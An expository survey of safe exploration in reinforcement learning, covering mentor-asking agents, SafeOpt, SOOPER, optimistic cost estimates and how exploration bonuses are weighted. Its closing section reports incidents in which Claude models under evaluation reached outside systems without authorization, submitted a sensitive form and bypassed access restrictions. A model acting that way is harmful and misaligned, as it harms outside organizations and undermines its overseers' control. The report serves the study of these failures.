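*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and an agent without help tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent ask an expert, another agent that had trained with the coin in varying places, and tested each method on 1,000 levels.

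The agent did better when it asked for help whenever it was uncertain which action to take, but it mostly asked at the wall, after it had already passed the coin. Using a separate detector for unusual observations to decide when to ask worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. Asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than asking when uncertain, because random questions were spread over the whole level and some came early enough to help.

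To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more systems in the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Both did far better than the other methods. The one that saw the screen asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that saw only the original agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues think the original agent never learned to represent the coin, because it could get its reward in training by running right. If so, it couldn't have noticed that the coin was out of place.

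The test covered one game and one training method, and missing the coin did no lasting harm. But the result shows a weakness in any novelty measure that relies on what a trained agent has learned to notice. Another way to decide when to ask for help is to train a system directly to make that decision. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that such systems struggled when the researchers added noise or blur to medical images. With noise, one method repeatedly deferred images that the classifier had labeled correctly and kept ones that the classifier had mislabeled.

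Language models can follow a written instruction about when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important details. In one, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent might let in the wrong person. Some versions of the instructions let the model quit at any time, while others required it to quit if it needed more information to act safely or couldn't rule out harm.

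Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the explicit instruction raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the instruction, perhaps because the models often quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety before → after | Helpfulness before → after |
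|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Some gain in safety is unsurprising, because an agent that stops takes no further harmful actions. The small loss of helpfulness is more informative, but the tasks were designed to make agents fail, and quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more on ordinary tasks. Stopping is safe only if the situation can wait. An agent that quits before sending money leaves the decision to the user, but one that stops halfway through a transfer or while driving a car may cause the harm it was trying to avoid.

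## Seeking information while avoiding danger

An agent that estimates reward and harm separately can give the same option both a bonus for uncertainty about its reward and a penalty for uncertainty about its harm.

Researchers usually set this up as a constrained decision problem (formally, a constrained Markov decision process). Besides its reward, each action has a cost, which is a number for the harm it does, such as 1 for every collision. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. The signed rule then needs a second line:

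score = reward estimate + w × uncertainty

condition: cost estimate + v × uncertainty ≤ budget

Both weights are positive here. Because v raises the predicted cost, it works as a penalty. Suppose options A and B from the start also have costs, there is a third option F, the budget is 1, and both weights are 1:

| Option | Reward estimate | Cost estimate | Uncertainty | Score | Cost for the condition |
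|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

F has the highest score but might exceed the budget, so the agent picks B. If it had subtracted the cost from the reward to get a single score, the bonus and the penalty would have cancelled out, and the agent would have stayed with A.

The agent can't try F to find out whether F is safe. But if B and F are similar, the agent can learn about F by trying B, and it may try F once its uncertainty about F falls to 0.40. Exploration here therefore both finds better options and increases the number of options the agent may try.

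### Testing outward from a safe point

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is an early method of this kind. It tunes the settings of a machine or a treatment by testing them one at a time, and no test may give a result below a fixed threshold. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical treatment, where the result is the patient's comfort. SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe and a limit on how fast the result can change between settings.

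Suppose comfort must stay at 40 or above and can change by at most 10 points per unit of the setting. At setting 5, the data put comfort between 60 and 70. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) lays out the steps that follow:

1. Use the lower ends of the intervals to work out which settings are safe. From a comfort of at least 60, it takes two units to fall to 40, so settings 3 to 7 are safe.
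2. Among these, find the settings that could be the best, going by the upper ends of their intervals.
3. Find the settings where a good result would prove more settings safe. If a test at setting 7 showed a comfort of at least 55, the safe range would extend to 8.5.
4. From both groups, test the setting with the widest interval.

SafeOpt is thus less likely to classify a setting as safe if its interval is wide, but more likely to test it once it has been classified as safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which adapts the method to flying robots, notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the edge of the safe set, so testing them expands the set efficiently. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety limits at once.

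The guarantee requires intervals that, with high probability, contain the true result for every setting throughout the run. To calculate such intervals, the user needs an upper limit on how complicated the unknown function is, which is very hard to derive from practical knowledge. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used rules of thumb instead, which void the guarantee. Valid intervals, however, can be so wide that the algorithm never leaves its starting set. Fiedler and colleagues' version keeps its safety guarantee without the limit on complexity, though it still needs the limit on how fast results can change. It also outperformed the existing methods on several kinds of test function.

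### Exploring among safe policies

SafeOpt works for controllers with a handful of settings, but a neural-network policy can have millions. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to whole policies by having the agent learn a model of its world. The agent treats a policy as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget under every model that fits the data. At first, the agent ignores reward and picks the safe policy that leads through the situations its model is most uncertain about. After a set number of episodes, it switches to pursuing reward, still within the safe set.

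The researchers tested how much ActSafe's pessimism about cost matters on two standard problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. They compared ActSafe with a version that used only the average prediction for cost and with OPAX, an exploration method that has no safety limits. ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while both others broke the limits. ActSafe covered the pendulum's possible states well, as OPAX did, while staying inside the safety boundary. In exchange, its final reward was lower than either alternative's.

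With camera images as input, ActSafe no longer avoided every violation, but it had far fewer than earlier methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In three navigation tasks with rare rewards, the bonus helped ActSafe do much better than an agent that pursued only reward, and ActSafe broke the safety limit just once.

### SOOPER step by step

Until ActSafe finishes its exploration phase, its reward can be arbitrarily poor. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe a method called SOOPER that seeks reward and information together. It starts with a conservative policy that is safe but not very good, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data. Each episode then goes as follows:

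1. The agent has an ensemble of neural networks that predict what will happen next. The spread of their predictions is its uncertainty.
2. It estimates the cost still to come if the conservative policy takes over after the next action. Each predicted step adds its cost plus λ times the uncertainty. With a large enough λ, the total is an upper limit on the cost in the worst plausible world, and the agent doesn't have to search for that world.
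3. Before each action, it adds this estimate to the cost it has already incurred.
4. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the conservative policy acts.
5. After the episode, it updates the networks and uses them as a simulator to train its own policy, with a bonus for uncertain steps.

Suppose a race car with a cost budget of 10 has incurred a cost of 3 and is considering an unfamiliar line through a bend. If it takes that line and then hands over to the conservative policy, the predicted further cost is 4 and the uncertainty adds up to 2. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the sum is 9, which is within budget, so the car takes the new line. If the uncertainty were 4, the sum would be 11 and the conservative policy would drive the bend instead, despite the same predicted cost. Later data on similar bends may reduce the uncertainty enough to allow the new line.

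In the simulator, the agent can try dangerous behavior without harming anything. When it fails the budget check, the episode ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the conservative policy would earn from that point. If that estimate is 20 and the agent could earn 35 by acting in a way that passes the check, it learns to act that way. On the cart-pole task and a simulated race car, a version without these early endings kept incurring high costs because it could not learn from its training when the conservative policy would step in.

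The same uncertainty therefore raises a step's reward in training and its cost in the budget check. When the reward and cost functions are also unknown, the agent adds its uncertainty about reward to the predicted reward and its uncertainty about cost to the predicted cost.

### What SOOPER guarantees and how it performed

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, as in the bandit guarantees. The proof assumes that the world changes smoothly, with known limits on how fast, that its randomness follows a bell curve, and that the true world is always among those the agent considers plausible. The conservative policy must be safe in every world that is plausible at the start, and the agent must return to a starting state after each episode.

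The weight λ in the proof is very large. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, random noise of 0.1 and intervals of two standard deviations on each side, the formula gives a λ of about 5,900, so a total uncertainty of 0.002 would use up a budget of 10. The practical version uses the spread of an ensemble, and the researchers varied λ directly in their experiments.

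SOOPER started with conservative policies trained in simulators whose physics differed from the test's, then continued learning on five tasks, including walking robots and the race car. It stayed within the limits throughout training on all five, and on each it performed at least as well as every other method that also stayed within them.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. The conservative policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the safety constraint during training. In another version of the experiment, the conservative policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

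On the cart-pole task, a higher λ made the agent stay within the limit more reliably, with a small loss of reward. A medium-sized bonus worked best. The agent failed to expand the set of safe policies when the bonus was small, and spent too much time exploring when it was large. The size of the bonus mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

A badly chosen bonus wastes time but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, which holds whichever policy proposes the actions. Nothing backs up the budget check, so if λ or the measured uncertainty is too low, the car takes the dangerous line.

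### Learning only what the task requires

SafeOpt expands its safe set in every direction, including directions that *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes as already known to be suboptimal. For example, a drone that has to fly through a gate gains little from learning how it handles at the far end of the room.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) use two plans to decide when the agent has learned enough. The optimistic plan has the highest reward possible in any plausible world, using any policy that is safe in at least one of them. The pessimistic plan has the highest reward the agent can be sure of while staying safe in all of them. Their algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring when the two rewards are close. For example, if the optimistic reward is 95, the pessimistic reward is 93 and the user accepts a gap of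 3, the agent stops because further exploration could gain at most 2, however little it knows about the rest of the world.

Until then, the agent looks for a path that is safe in every plausible world and passes through an uncertain place in at least one of them. It may not arrive where it planned, because it doesn't yet know how its controls work, but that doesn't matter, since a large enough deviation from the plan is also informative.

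SageDynX also works without resets, which ActSafe and SOOPER require. A drone in flight, for example, can't jump back to its starting point after each attempt. Every path the agent considers must end in a known safe region, though the agent doesn't have to go back there as long as it could. The safety limits apply at every moment, which is stricter than limiting only the expected total. But the agent can never reach a safe policy if it would have to go through unsafe ones first.

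Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone tracing a heart shape and a car following a racetrack. They compared SageDynX with a two-stage agent that spent its first 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) exploring before it pursued the task. On both tasks, SageDynX's total regret was about a tenth of the two-stage agent's.

### Should cost estimates be optimistic too?

The methods described so far all treat an uncertain cost as high. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) treat it as low in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, because they think caution can keep an agent from discovering the safe option.

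In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, an agent has to cross a maze with a cost limit of 5. The long path always costs 4. The short path earns more reward and costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so an ordinary constrained agent takes it. A risk-averse agent judges each path by its worst 5% of outcomes, where the short path costs 20, so it should take the long one. But an existing risk-averse method, WCSAC, sometimes took neither path and failed to reach the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so didn't explore that path enough to correct the estimate.

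Their method, ORAC, still focuses on the worst outcomes but is optimistic where its cost estimates are uncertain. It trains several networks to estimate the cost and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average. Suppose two networks put the cost of the long path at 4 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so an agent that goes by the average stays away. With the weight the researchers used in the maze, ORAC's estimate is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, so it tries the path.

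Over ten runs, ORAC learned to take the long path every time, compared with 60% for WCSAC. With a 10% chance of a guard, the figures were 80% and 30%. Its advantage was much smaller in two robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10. The costs below are averages over the worst half or quarter of episodes, depending on which of these the agent had trained to keep within the limit:

| Task | Worst share | Reward, WCSAC → ORAC | Cost, WCSAC → ORAC |
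|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 50% | 33.8 → 34.2 | 8.7 → 8.9 |
| Reach a goal | 25% | 32.1 → 32.8 | 10.6 → 10.0 |
| Press buttons | 50% | 14.2 → 13.9 | 11.9 → 9.6 |
| Press buttons | 25% | 10.1 → 11.2 | 11.4 → 12.7 |

All these differences are within the variation between runs. They also describe the finished policy, not the harm done while it was learning. McCarthy and colleagues say plainly that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at deployment. (It collects data with one policy and deploys another.)

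WCSAC's result in the maze doesn't show that SOOPER's kind of pessimism would fail. WCSAC guards against bad luck, but it has no penalty for missing knowledge and no bonus for visiting uncertain places that are safe. The worry about pessimism is still reasonable, because even valid confidence intervals can keep SafeOpt from exploring at all.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, try to limit the harm that ORAC may do in training. Like ORAC, their agent, COX-Q, shifts its actions toward those that look promising under optimistic estimates, but only as far as the average cost estimate allows. If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and a full shift would add 4, the agent makes half the shift. It also makes smaller shifts when its recent costs have been above the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that this doesn't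 control the cost early in training, when the estimates are unreliable.

Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that looks for safe actions is likely to underestimate how dangerous they are. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this underestimation as a key cause of safety violations during training. Its method stores unsafe states in memory and adds a penalty for being near them. The penalty depends on similarity to known dangers rather than on novelty, so the agent has to encounter a danger before the memory can help.

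To compare the risks, suppose that the errors in a cost estimate follow a bell curve centered on zero and that an option only just passes the agent's check:

| Uncertainty in the cost check | Chance that the option exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| Add one standard deviation | 16% |
| Ignore it | 50% |
| Subtract one standard deviation | 84% |

The drawback of adding the uncertainty is that the agent turns down some safe options. ORAC's choice can make sense in a simulator, where collisions do no harm and the agent needs to be safe only afterward, but on a real car the same mistakes would cause real crashes.

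### What the two-sign design needs

Someone first has to define harm numerically. In the race car experiment, harm was measured as the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tire, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. Hitting a cat on the track would have counted as zero harm, and the agent might even have earned a bonus for the unfamiliar encounter. A limit on expected harm can also allow rare disasters. A policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 5,000 units of harm has an expected harm of 5, which is within a limit of 10.

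The uncertainty estimate has to be large enough wherever the agent might be wrong about danger. Jiménez and colleagues found that common methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty, which is a particular problem here because the budget check and the bonus use the same estimate. An untrained neural network provides no useful warning, so for the tasks with camera images, As and colleagues gave their agent 200,000 practice steps in which violations didn't count. They compare this to collecting the first data under supervision, but in the real world someone would have to make that period safe.

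The agent also needs a safe policy to start from, which it can learn offline. In one of SOOPER's experiments, the conservative policy came from training MOPO, which subtracts uncertainty from the reward, on two million recorded steps. Penalizing uncertainty during offline training thus produced the policy that later made exploration safe. The starting policy doesn't have to perform well, since SOOPER reached about the same final performance from three policies with different degrees of caution.

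A safe policy is useful even to an agent that doesn't yet know the costs of its actions. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs only that policy until it has estimated the costs, and then begins to explore. An agent with no safe policy can't use any of the methods that guarantee safety during learning, so it has to rely on a mentor or accept some harm.

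## Changing the weight between training and deployment

Designers often want an agent to explore during training and stick to its task once people use it. Removing the novelty bonus at deployment may be too late, because the agent has already learned a policy that pursues rewards and bonuses together. If it learned a single value for the sum of the two, there is no separate novelty term to switch off.

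Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, use a room with a coin in it to show how far apart the two goals can be. The room has 15 by 15 cells. Picking up the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. An agent that pursues only reward takes the shortest path to the coin. Now let every cell that the agent enters for the first time in an episode pay a bonus b. An agent ten steps from the coin can compare two plans:

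walk straight to the coin: 1 + 10b

spend the whole episode on new cells: 200b

The second plan is worth more once b exceeds 1/190, or about half a percent of the coin's value. The conflict arises because collecting the coin ends the episode. Badia and colleagues note that if the room stayed open afterward, the explorer could collect the coin first and then look around.

A bonus that resets every episode never wears off, and one based on lifetime visit counts wears off slowly. For example, a bonus of 5/√n, where n is the number of visits, falls to 1 after 25 visits and to 0.1 after 2,500. With 1,000 state-action pairs, an agent would need 2.5 million evenly spread steps to bring the bonus down to 0.1 everywhere. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, point out that such a bonus reaches zero only after infinitely many visits. They also tracked the bonus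 from random network distillation (RND) on two simulated robot tasks. It never approached zero on either task, and it rose during training on one of them, a maze for a four-legged robot.

### Retraining on everything the explorer saw

Mark and colleagues' solution is to let one policy gather the data and another one use them. They call the method OOO, for "offline-to-online-to-offline":

1. Train an exploring policy on an existing dataset, if there is one, with a novelty bonus added to the task reward.
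2. Let this policy act in the world for a fixed number of steps, and keep training it on the old and new data.
3. Train a new policy from scratch on all the data, with a cautious offline method and no bonus. This is the policy to deploy.

The novelty weight w is positive in the first two steps. In the third, the method drops the novelty bonus and guards against overestimating the value of actions. The agent has no trials left by then, so the usual argument for pessimism on fixed data applies, although here an explorer has just widened the data's coverage.

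In a simple maze, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal behind a wall. The dataset shows only a long route over the top of the wall, but the best route goes under it. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that avoids evaluating actions missing from the data, keeps to the long route even when it continues training online. With a count-based bonus weighted by a coefficient of 5, the agent explores far more of the maze and sometimes reaches the goal by going under the wall.

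But the agent's own policy is now worse than before. The bonus for any spot it has visited fewer than about 25 times is larger than the goal's reward, and the best policy for the reward and bonus combined doesn't head for the goal at all. A new policy trained on the same data without the bonus finds the best route, even though no single trip in the data followed it, because the Bellman equation can join good stretches from different trips.

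Mark and colleagues added OOO to three existing methods. Cal-QL is another offline method that can continue online, and RLPD is an online method.

| Base method | Tasks | Score without OOO | Score with OOO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | six tasks with a simulated hand or kitchen | 66.7 | 84.3 | 26% |
| Cal-QL | the same six, with less training | 65.6 | 75.0 | 14% |
| RLPD with an RND bonus | two running tasks with rare rewards | 27.5 | 73.0 | 165% |

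The rows measure slightly different things. IQL and Cal-QL had no bonus before, so their gains combine the effects of exploration and retraining. RLPD scored zero without a bonus, so its 165% gain is relative to a version that already explored. That figure comes from two tasks where results varied widely between runs. The runs on these tasks also used a stronger bonus and trained the final policy on successful steps more often. Cal-QL improved on average, but its score on one kitchen task fell from 85.0 to 71.6.

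OOO made the most difference when the dataset contained no successful attempts. In one test, the recordings showed a hand picking up a hammer but ended before the hammer hit the nail. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, IQL scored 6 after further online training, and OOO with IQL scored 104.

Two further tests suggest that neither a fresh start nor removing the bonus was enough to produce the gains. A fresh start could help because a network that trains for a long time can become slow to learn, but a new policy that started from scratch and kept the bonus did much worse. The researchers also retrained without the bonus on exactly the same data using TD3, a standard online algorithm. Its value estimates exploded, and the policy was useless on both tasks they tried. TD3 is already mildly pessimistic, since it uses the lower of two value estimates, so the final retraining apparently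 needs stronger protection.

OOO needs no extra trials, but it needs more computation because it trains a second policy. Its results can also depend on the settings of the final stage, a problem it shares with other offline methods.

### An explorer and a cautious policy side by side

OOO produces its cautious policy at the end. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, instead train an optimistic and a pessimistic policy at the same time. Their method, DAC, has two networks that estimate the value of each action, and it uses the signed rule in this form:

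score = average of the two estimates + w × half the gap between them

If the networks give 5 and 9, the average is 7 and half the gap is 2. With w = −1 the score is 5, the lower estimate, and with w = 1 it is 9. The optimistic policy picks the agent's actions in training. The pessimistic policy supplies the values for updating the networks, and it is the one the researchers evaluate.

The pessimistic policy learns from data that the optimistic policy collected, so if the two behave too differently, the data will cover the pessimistic policy's actions poorly. DAC therefore measures the distance between the policies. When they are too far apart, it lowers the optimistic policy's w and pulls that policy back toward the pessimistic one. When they are too similar, it raises w and weakens the pull.

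Both parts of DAC improve its performance. With 2 network updates per step, removing the pull reduced the score to 42% of the full method's, and using the optimistic policy for everything reduced it to 8%. With 16 updates per step, the figures were 77% and 17%. Over 30 simulated tasks, DAC matched the final performance of the best competing method in 60% of the steps, and its second policy added about 15% to the computing time.

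Nauman and Cygan also observe that a penalty, like a bonus, leaves a bias behind. As long as the two networks disagree, an agent that maximizes the lower estimate isn't maximizing expected reward, which Nauman and Cygan interpret as an aversion to the risk that the estimates are wrong. Someone who wants a neutral policy at deployment therefore has to watch for leftover penalties as well as leftover bonuses.

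### Letting results set the weight

DAC adjusts w based on the distance between two policies, whether or not the exploration leads to more reward. Other methods adjust w based on the reward the agent earns.

Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), one of the methods that Nauman and Cygan compare with DAC, treats the choice of w as a bandit problem. Before each episode it picks either w = −1 or w = 0. TOP becomes more likely to repeat that choice if the reward is higher than in the previous episode, and less likely if the reward is lower. Zero counts as the optimistic choice because learned values already tend to be too high.

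The better setting varies from task to task. In simulations, a running "half-cheetah" did better with zero and a one-legged hopper did better with −1, and TOP roughly matched the better setting on each. On a four-legged robot, TOP became more pessimistic for the first half of training and more optimistic after that, the opposite of a schedule that explores first and turns cautious later.

Agent57 uses a bandit to choose the weight of its novelty bonus. It learns 32 policies with different bonus weights, ranging upward from zero, and each policy has its own discount factor. Policies with larger weights plan less far ahead. At the start of each episode, the bandit picks a policy based on game scores from recent episodes only, since all 32 policies keep changing. These scores exclude the novelty bonus, so the bandit is less likely to pick a policy that explores new rooms without scoring.

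The policy the bandit chose most often depended on the game. In Hero, it generally chose a large bonus and a short planning horizon throughout. In James Bond and three other games, it began with such policies and later moved to ones with a smaller bonus and a longer horizon. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark. Adjusting the bonus accounted for only part of the bandit's benefit. When Badia and colleagues added the bandit to an agent with no bonus, where it could change only the discount factor, the average score on ten difficult games still rose by close to 20 points on a scale where human level is 100.

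Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight continuously. Their method, EIPO, trains one policy for game points alone and another for points plus an RND bonus. The aim is for the second policy to earn as many points as the best possible points-only policy. That policy is unknown, so EIPO uses the first one in its place. The second policy maximizes:

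(1 + α) × points + bonus

Dividing by 1 + α shows that this is the same as giving the bonus a weight of w = 1/(1 + α). EIPO then updates α by comparing the two policies:

new α = α − step size × (points of the second policy − points of the first)

With α = 1, w is 0.50. If the step size is 0.01 and the second policy earns 80 points while the first earns 100, α rises to 1.2 and w falls to 0.45. If the second policy earns 120 instead, α falls to 0.8 and w rises to 0.56. So the bonus grows when it raises the agent's score and shrinks when it lowers the score.

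Across 61 Atari games, an agent with a fixed RND bonus had a 49% chance of beating an agent without one, so the bonus didn't help on a typical game. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the agent without a bonus and a 59% chance of beating one whose bonus shrank on a preset schedule. In most games w fell during training, as it would on such a schedule, but in Carnival it rose toward the end, and the score jumped at the same time. On the games where an RND bonus helps most, EIPO's advantage over an improved version of the ordinary RND agent was within the margin of error. EIPO's main benefit is avoiding the harm that a bonus does on other games. In preliminary tests with a different novelty measure, the gains were less consistent.

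In each of these methods, the designer limits the choice between a bonus and a penalty in advance. TOP picked from −1 and 0 in its tests, which excludes a bonus, while the weights in Agent57 and EIPO can't go below zero, which excludes a penalty.

### What it takes to learn a weight

All three methods evaluate a weight by acting on it, which takes many trials. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass it on the last one, Skiing. At 60 frames per second, that is about 41 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) builds on Agent57, and the 200-fold speed-up in its title would still leave about 75 days of play.

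Most of that experience goes into learning the games themselves. But comparing two weights can take a long time even for an agent that has stopped learning. If their average scores differ by 10 points and the scores of single episodes have a standard deviation of 50, the agent needs about 200 episodes with each weight before the difference is twice its standard error. Agent57 can play that many episodes because losing a game does it no lasting harm.

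A robot may not be able to learn the size of its novelty bonus by trial and error. Suppose a large bonus raises its score but gives it a 1% chance of wrecking itself in each episode. Its chance of surviving 200 episodes with that bonus is about 13%. The large bonus earns higher scores until the accident, so a bandit algorithm would choose it more and more often. After the accident, the robot can't run another episode with a smaller bonus.

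Weights learned from results therefore can't protect an agent against a harm that ends the trials. The agent needs a simulator in which accidents don't matter, or a separate safety check like SOOPER's. The score must also measure what people care about, and failure to do so becomes a serious problem when a learned reward model grades a language model's outputs.

### When a deployed agent has to find things out

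Seeking novelty in training and avoiding it in deployment suits an agent that has already seen everything it will meet. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows why this rule can fail when conditions are new.

Their first example is a robot that feeds otters. It trains in a few zoos and then has to find the otters in a new one. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It has learned to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. If it reads new maps correctly less than 95% of the time, it should look through the windows instead. An agent that learned only to do what worked best in training wouldn't do that.

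The map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense, but the robot doesn't know how to read this particular map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as a hidden part of the world, which makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard term for a task with hidden parts. In the "epistemic POMDP", each episode takes place in a world drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, with likelier worlds drawn more often. The agent can learn which world it is in only from what happens next. If the agent's initial beliefs are right, a policy's average reward in this imaginary task equals its expected reward in the new conditions.

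This is Bayes-adaptive planning applied to deployment. The main difference is that the agent has only one test episode to use what it learns. Ghosh and colleagues therefore expect the best policies to explore less than methods such as posterior sampling, which incur early losses to learn thoroughly.

#### The guessing game

One test of the idea used pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one brings a penalty of 1 and another try with the same picture, up to 20 times. After training on 10,000 pictures with a standard algorithm, the agent gave the same answer at every step, so if its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated the mistake until the episode ended. This flaw didn't show in training because the agent could learn the answer for every training picture.

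For a picture that is a sneaker with probability 0.6, a boot with probability 0.3 and a sandal with probability 0.1, the possible strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always guess "sneaker" | −8.0 |
| Guess at random each time, in proportion to the probabilities | −1.9 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to their square roots | −1.7 |
| Guess "sneaker", then "boot", then "sandal" | −0.5 |

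The first strategy fails 40% of the time and loses 20 points each time it fails. The last one is a process of elimination, which Ghosh and colleagues proved is the best possible strategy. It makes one mistake if the picture shows a boot and two if it shows a sandal, so it loses 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 points on average. An agent that can't remember its past guesses has to guess at random, and if it has unlimited tries, the square-root rule is its best strategy. That rule guesses unlikely answers more often than their probabilities would suggest, because an agent that rarely guesses them can lose many points before it gets one right.

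An agent doesn't need a novelty bonus to use process of elimination. It says "boot" because feedback has ruled out "sneaker". But a large novelty penalty could do damage by making the agent repeat its most familiar answer after that answer has failed.

The best strategy depends on the rules. If the episode ended after one guess, the agent should name the most likely item. If each mistake carried a penalty of 10, elimination would lose 5 on average. An agent that could ask a person for the answer, for a penalty of 3, should then ask before guessing.

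#### The same uncertainty with and without memory

Another of Ghosh and colleagues' examples supports caution. In one of two equally likely worlds, action X gives a reward of 1 per step and action Y gives −2. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Waiting gives 0 in both. X and Y each average −0.5, so an agent with no memory should always wait, even though waiting isn't the best action in either world.

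An agent that sees and remembers its reward should instead try X once, continue if X gives a reward of 1, and switch to Y otherwise. The trial loses 0.5 on average, and every later step gains 1, so trying X is worthwhile with as few as two steps. Both agents start with the same uncertainty about the same actions, but that uncertainty should attract this agent because it can use the result of the trial, and repel the other because it can't.

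#### Results in unfamiliar game levels

Planning over every possible world is too hard in practice, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

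The combined policy acts decisively where the individual policies agree and tries different actions where they disagree. With two policies and two actions, for example, if both policies go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. If one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time.

The agents trained on 200 levels of each of four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new game levels, and were then tested on levels from the full range. LEEP did clearly better than PPO, a standard algorithm, on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about equally well on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, training made PPO worse on new levels, but it did not make LEEP worse. On Maze, taking each action's highest probability across the four policies worked better than averaging the policies, so part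 of the benefit came from keeping any action that at least one policy favored.

LEEP has no memory within an episode and doesn't plan its actions to gather information. Its success shows that some trial and error helps in new levels, but not that an agent can explore them efficiently. Ni and colleagues' 2025 agent comes closer to efficient exploration because it learns to briefly test an unrecorded option after deployment. Both agents lose only some reward when an attempt goes badly. In the guessing game, the agent also gets prompt feedback and another chance, but many deployed systems get neither.

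### When a test reaches the outside world

The first half of the rule, seeking novelty in training, assumes that training and testing happen in a closed environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this assumption failed. The company was testing its Claude models' hacking skills and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models ran without the released versions' cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

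A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder incidents, some on live websites of US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

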